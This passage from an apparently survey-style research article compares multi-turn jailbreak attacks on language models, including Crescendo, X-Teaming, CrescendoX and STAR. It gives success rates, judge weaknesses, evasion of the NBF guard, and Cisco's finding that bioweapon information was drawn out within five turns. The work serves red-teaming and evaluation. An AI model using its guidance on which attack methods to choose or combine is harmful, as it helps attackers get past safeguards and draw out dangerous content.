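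The unanimous rates may be too low, because they count a harmful reply only if all three judges catch it. If each judge catches 80% of harmful replies and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on only 51% of them.

They may also be unfair to attacks that use lenient judges. Foot-in-the-Door uses its own judge during the search. If that judge wrongly counts a harmless reply as a success, the program stops, although continuing might have produced a harmful one. The 17.6% shows how many of its successes a stricter check confirmed, but not how well the same search would do with a better judge.

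With the small budget and all three judges, the ranking on the four models is:

| Model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | Foot-in-the-Door | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |

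Crescendo leads on three models and X-Teaming leads on GPT-5. With 159 goals, chance could produce a gap of roughly ten points between two attacks, so the order of Crescendo and X-Teaming is uncertain on every model. Both are clearly ahead of the other three attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently despite its simple design, and this holds for ten interactions per goal. But with 50 interactions per goal and all three judges, X-Teaming beat Crescendo on all four models, by 7 to 19 points. A tester or attacker who can run that many interactions should probably choose X-Teaming.

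### Which parts of an attack matter

Because the attacks share one program, the researchers could replace one part of Crescendo at a time with the equivalent from another attack. Replacing the part that writes messages reduced Crescendo's success substantially. Replacing the part that revises a failed message, or the part that decides whether to continue, had a smaller effect.

An attack can be strong without reading the replies. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. SEMA is one of those three, and it succeeded on 79.8% of goals with GPT-4.1-mini. It had learned from many practice attacks which plans tend to work, so training may be able to substitute for feedback during the attack.

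Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising them and for continuing. The resulting method, CrescendoX, outperformed both on 19 of 21 models. The gain was large on some models, such as Grok 4.1 Fast, where CrescendoX scored 81.1%, compared with 49.7% for Crescendo and 62.3% for X-Teaming. On Gemini 3 Pro, CrescendoX scored 63.5% and Crescendo 62.9%, a difference of one goal.

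The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, against which plain Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% and 21.4% of goals respectively, CrescendoX on 24.5% and 18.2%, and X-Teaming on 3.1% and 0.6%. All these figures come from the five-point judge alone, so they aren't comparable with the unanimous rates.

CrescendoX also did well against NBF, a guard designed to block unsafe conversations. With the guard, its success rate fell from 88.7% to 84.1% of goals on Llama-3-70B and from 84.3% to 81.1% on GPT-4o.

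### Whether repetition explains the success

A sceptic could attribute most of these results to persistence. Replies are random, a generator may send 50 messages for one goal, and a single harmful reply counts as a success, so sending 50 separate prompts might work just as well.

SEMA outperforms Jailbreak-R1, an attack that uses single prompts, but by much less than their one-attempt success rates suggest. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench goals with one attempt and 96.8% with five. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15.1% with one attempt and 93.5% with fifty. If a SEMA conversation has five messages, its five attempts take 25 messages, half as many as Jailbreak-R1's fifty.

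On some models, a single prompt can work well without repeated attempts. ADV-LLM, another single-prompt attack, succeeded on 69.2% of HarmBench goals with Llama-3.1-8B in one attempt, compared with 70.6% for SEMA and 34.0% for Crescendo. But ADV-LLM was trained on a closely related Llama model. Its success rate was 29.6% on GPT-4.1-mini and zero on gpt-oss-20b.

Comparing MT-JailBench's two budgets on GPT-5 shows that extra attempts help less than simple repetition would predict. If every interaction had the same independent chance of success on every goal, the small-budget results would predict that with 50 interactions Chain of Attack would reach 95%, X-Teaming 85% and Crescendo 76%. By their own judges, they reached 81%, 57% and 24%. They fell short because some goals are much harder than others and an attack may stop before it has used its whole budget.

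Zhang and colleagues tested whether a generator needs a list of different strategies or can run the same one repeatedly. They gave the message-writing methods of Crescendo and X-Teaming the same rules for revising and continuing, then ran each up to 15 times on every goal. Crescendo used one general strategy with increased randomness, while X-Teaming used a different prepared strategy each time. Crescendo got most of its successes in the first few runs and X-Teaming improved more slowly, but they ended up about level.

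The prepared strategies made little difference to how much the conversations varied. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming's opening messages varied more from run to run than Crescendo's, with an average similarity of 0.77 compared with 0.81, but over all turns the averages were 0.81 and 0.82. The conversations may have grown alike because they all had the same goal.

So random sampling can replace a list of strategies. The experiment doesn't show that multiple turns are unnecessary, because each sample was a whole conversation.

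To isolate the effect of multiple turns, one has to compare single prompts with conversations while allowing one attempt at each. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals, and single prompts written by ADV-LLM for the same goals. The scripts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn scripts did up to 44.8 points better.

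The comparison favours the scripts in several ways. Song and colleagues kept only scripts that had already worked well on the models they used for selection. The single prompts came from a different program, whose success varies widely between models. And if someone picks the categories where single prompts did worst, part of the gap will be due to chance and wouldn't recur in a second test.

The judges are another weakness. On DeepSeek-7B, the scripts succeeded 83.3% of the time according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o-mini. When people checked a sample, they found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of that model's harmless replies, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with people only 13.4% of the time. Allowing ten attempts also raised the scripts' success rate, from 26.6% to 77.9% according to GPT-4o-mini.

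*M2S* (2025) reports that people holding multi-turn conversations succeeded on over 70% of HarmBench goals against defences that kept automated single-prompt attacks below 10%. Those people were experts who spent a lot of time on each attack, so the two kinds of attack differed in more than the number of turns.

The best evidence that turns matter comes from a smaller experiment by Feng and colleagues. They trained versions of SEMA that could use at most 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 turns. The judge scored only the last reply, so extra turns gave the attacker no extra chances to succeed. Success against Qwen2.5-3B still rose as the limit increased to seven turns, but it fell at ten, perhaps because the small attacking model couldn't write good plans of that length.

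Even here, the total amount of text rose and fell with the success rate. A single long prompt with the same content might have worked as well, as many of the flattened conversations in Ha and colleagues' study did. But repetition can't explain the result, or why escalating conversations did so much better than persistent ones of about the same length.

The sceptic is therefore right about the highest reported success rates, which depend heavily on many attempts and lenient judges. But the content of the earlier messages still makes a large difference to the success rate when each attack gets one attempt and only the last reply is judged.

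### Cisco's tests and newer models

The largest recent comparison covers models that companies offer only as a service. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report Cisco published in May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, adapting the messages as they went.

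| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Lowest of the 15 models | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Highest of the 15 models | 64.9% | 88.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5 under multi-turn attack, though the two models showed almost no difference on single prompts.

Multi-turn attacks weren't always more successful than single prompts. All three of Amazon's Nova models failed less often against them, and Nova Lite's failure rate was 34.7 percentage points lower. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the gap isn't due only to the number of turns. If a model fails often on single prompts but rarely in conversations, testing it only in conversations would be as misleading as testing it only on single prompts.

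Cisco's rates also have a different denominator from the others. Conley and Chang divide successful attacks by total attacks, and they made an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be considerably higher.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Switching on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before replying, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.8 points. No model in that test exceeded 88.3%, so the rate with reasoning on was at most 43.5%. Yet CrescendoX succeeded on 81.1% of goals against the same model with reasoning on. The two tests counted success differently, but reasoning may protect much less against a strong attack than against ordinary ones.

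In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, an article in The Next Web, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article gives success rates of 8% to 88% on 15 models, which matches the May report. That range covers all of Cisco's multi-turn attacks, including ones about milder harms such as profanity, so the 88% isn't a success rate for biological weapons.

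Conley and Chang tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that a finished product may have. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but that doesn't show how either would do against CrescendoX or Cisco's attacks.

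### STAR against X-Teaming

STAR is the closest of the generators to a stateful method because its design starts from the idea that a conversation moves through states. But it uses the judge's score to guide its attacks and doesn't learn a state model. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared STAR with X-Teaming on HarmBench.

| Model | STAR | X-Teaming | Source of the X-Teaming figure |
|---|---|---|---|
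| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 94.3% | Copied from the X-Teaming paper |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 67.9% | Copied |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.1% | 87.4% | Copied |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 84.9% | Copied |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.0% | 85.5% | Run again by Li, Zhang and colleagues |

Only the last row compares the two under conditions the researchers controlled, and the gap there is 3.5 points. They describe their test set as 50 goals, so each goal is worth two points. A rate of 94.5% can't come from a single pass over 50 goals, so they must have averaged several passes or used more goals. Either way, a 3.5-point lead could easily be chance.

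The copied figures depend on the original judge and budget. X-Teaming's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 94.3% to 59.8% in MT-JailBench, which used ten interactions and three judges. STAR's rate might fall just as far under those conditions.

On the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, STAR's lead was larger on all three target models: 94% to 85.5% on Llama-3-8B, 100% to 86% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 96% to 94% on GPT-4o. STAR also needed less text, an average of 29,000 tokens (fragments of text) compared with 37,000 for X-Teaming. These averages count only what the target model reads before a success, not the work of the helper model that writes STAR's messages.

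STAR's lead may come partly from hiding the target's refusals behind invented replies, which users of ordinary chat products can't insert. Li, He and colleagues rule out such replies in Mastermind, so its results are a better guide to what those users could achieve.

### Comparing the approaches at equal cost

None of these studies compares a learned state model with an attack generator. MT-JailBench compares generators with one another, and STAR treats the state as a way to interpret its results. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence on whether learning a chatbot's states would find failures faster.

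Such an experiment would be practical. One generator working through 159 goals with ten interactions each needs at most 1,590 replies from the target. The smallest campaign for the invented health chatbot needs 480, or about three per goal, so a state model would have to save each attack three of its ten interactions to make up for the replies used to learn it. This assumes that one model serves all the goals; if each kind of harm needs its own, the number of replies needed for learning rises quickly.

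A fair experiment would have to count every reply from the target, including those used for learning. *Not All Turns Matter* follows a similar rule when it compares single prompts with conversations of up to five turns. It gives PAIR, an attack that keeps revising a single prompt, five tries at the target. The judges that decide the result should also differ from those that guide the search, or the comparison would repeat Foot-in-the-Door's problem.

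A success rate would capture only part of a state model's result, because the model should also predict how often new conversations fail. Attack generators don't make that prediction. The table compares the main approaches on what they measure, what they cost and what they can guarantee. The costs are for one target model and exclude judging.

| Approach | What it measures | Example of the cost | What it guarantees |
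|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt benchmark | How often first replies to a fixed list of requests are harmful | 400 replies for HarmBench | Nothing about later turns |
| Scripted conversations | How often known attacks still work | About 21,000–62,000 replies for all the scripts of Song and colleagues | Nothing about new conversations |
| Attack generator | The share of goals that one search achieves within its budget | Up to 1,590 or 7,950 replies per attack in the tests by Zhang and colleagues | A confirmed success proves that the model can fail, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is safe |
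| Random conversations, as in C3LLM | The failure rate for a stated distribution of conversations | 17,000 replies for 68 goals, with 50 five-turn conversations each | Confidence limits for that distribution, if the judge is right |
| Learned state model | How likely each message class is to change the state | 480–13,824 replies for the health chatbot, with saved histories | None, so the tester has to check its predictions on new conversations |
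| W-method | Whether a system matches its state model | 26 tests for the login server, nearly 1.5 million conversations for a small chatbot model | A match on every sequence of the chosen inputs, but only if replies aren't random and the number of extra states has a known limit |
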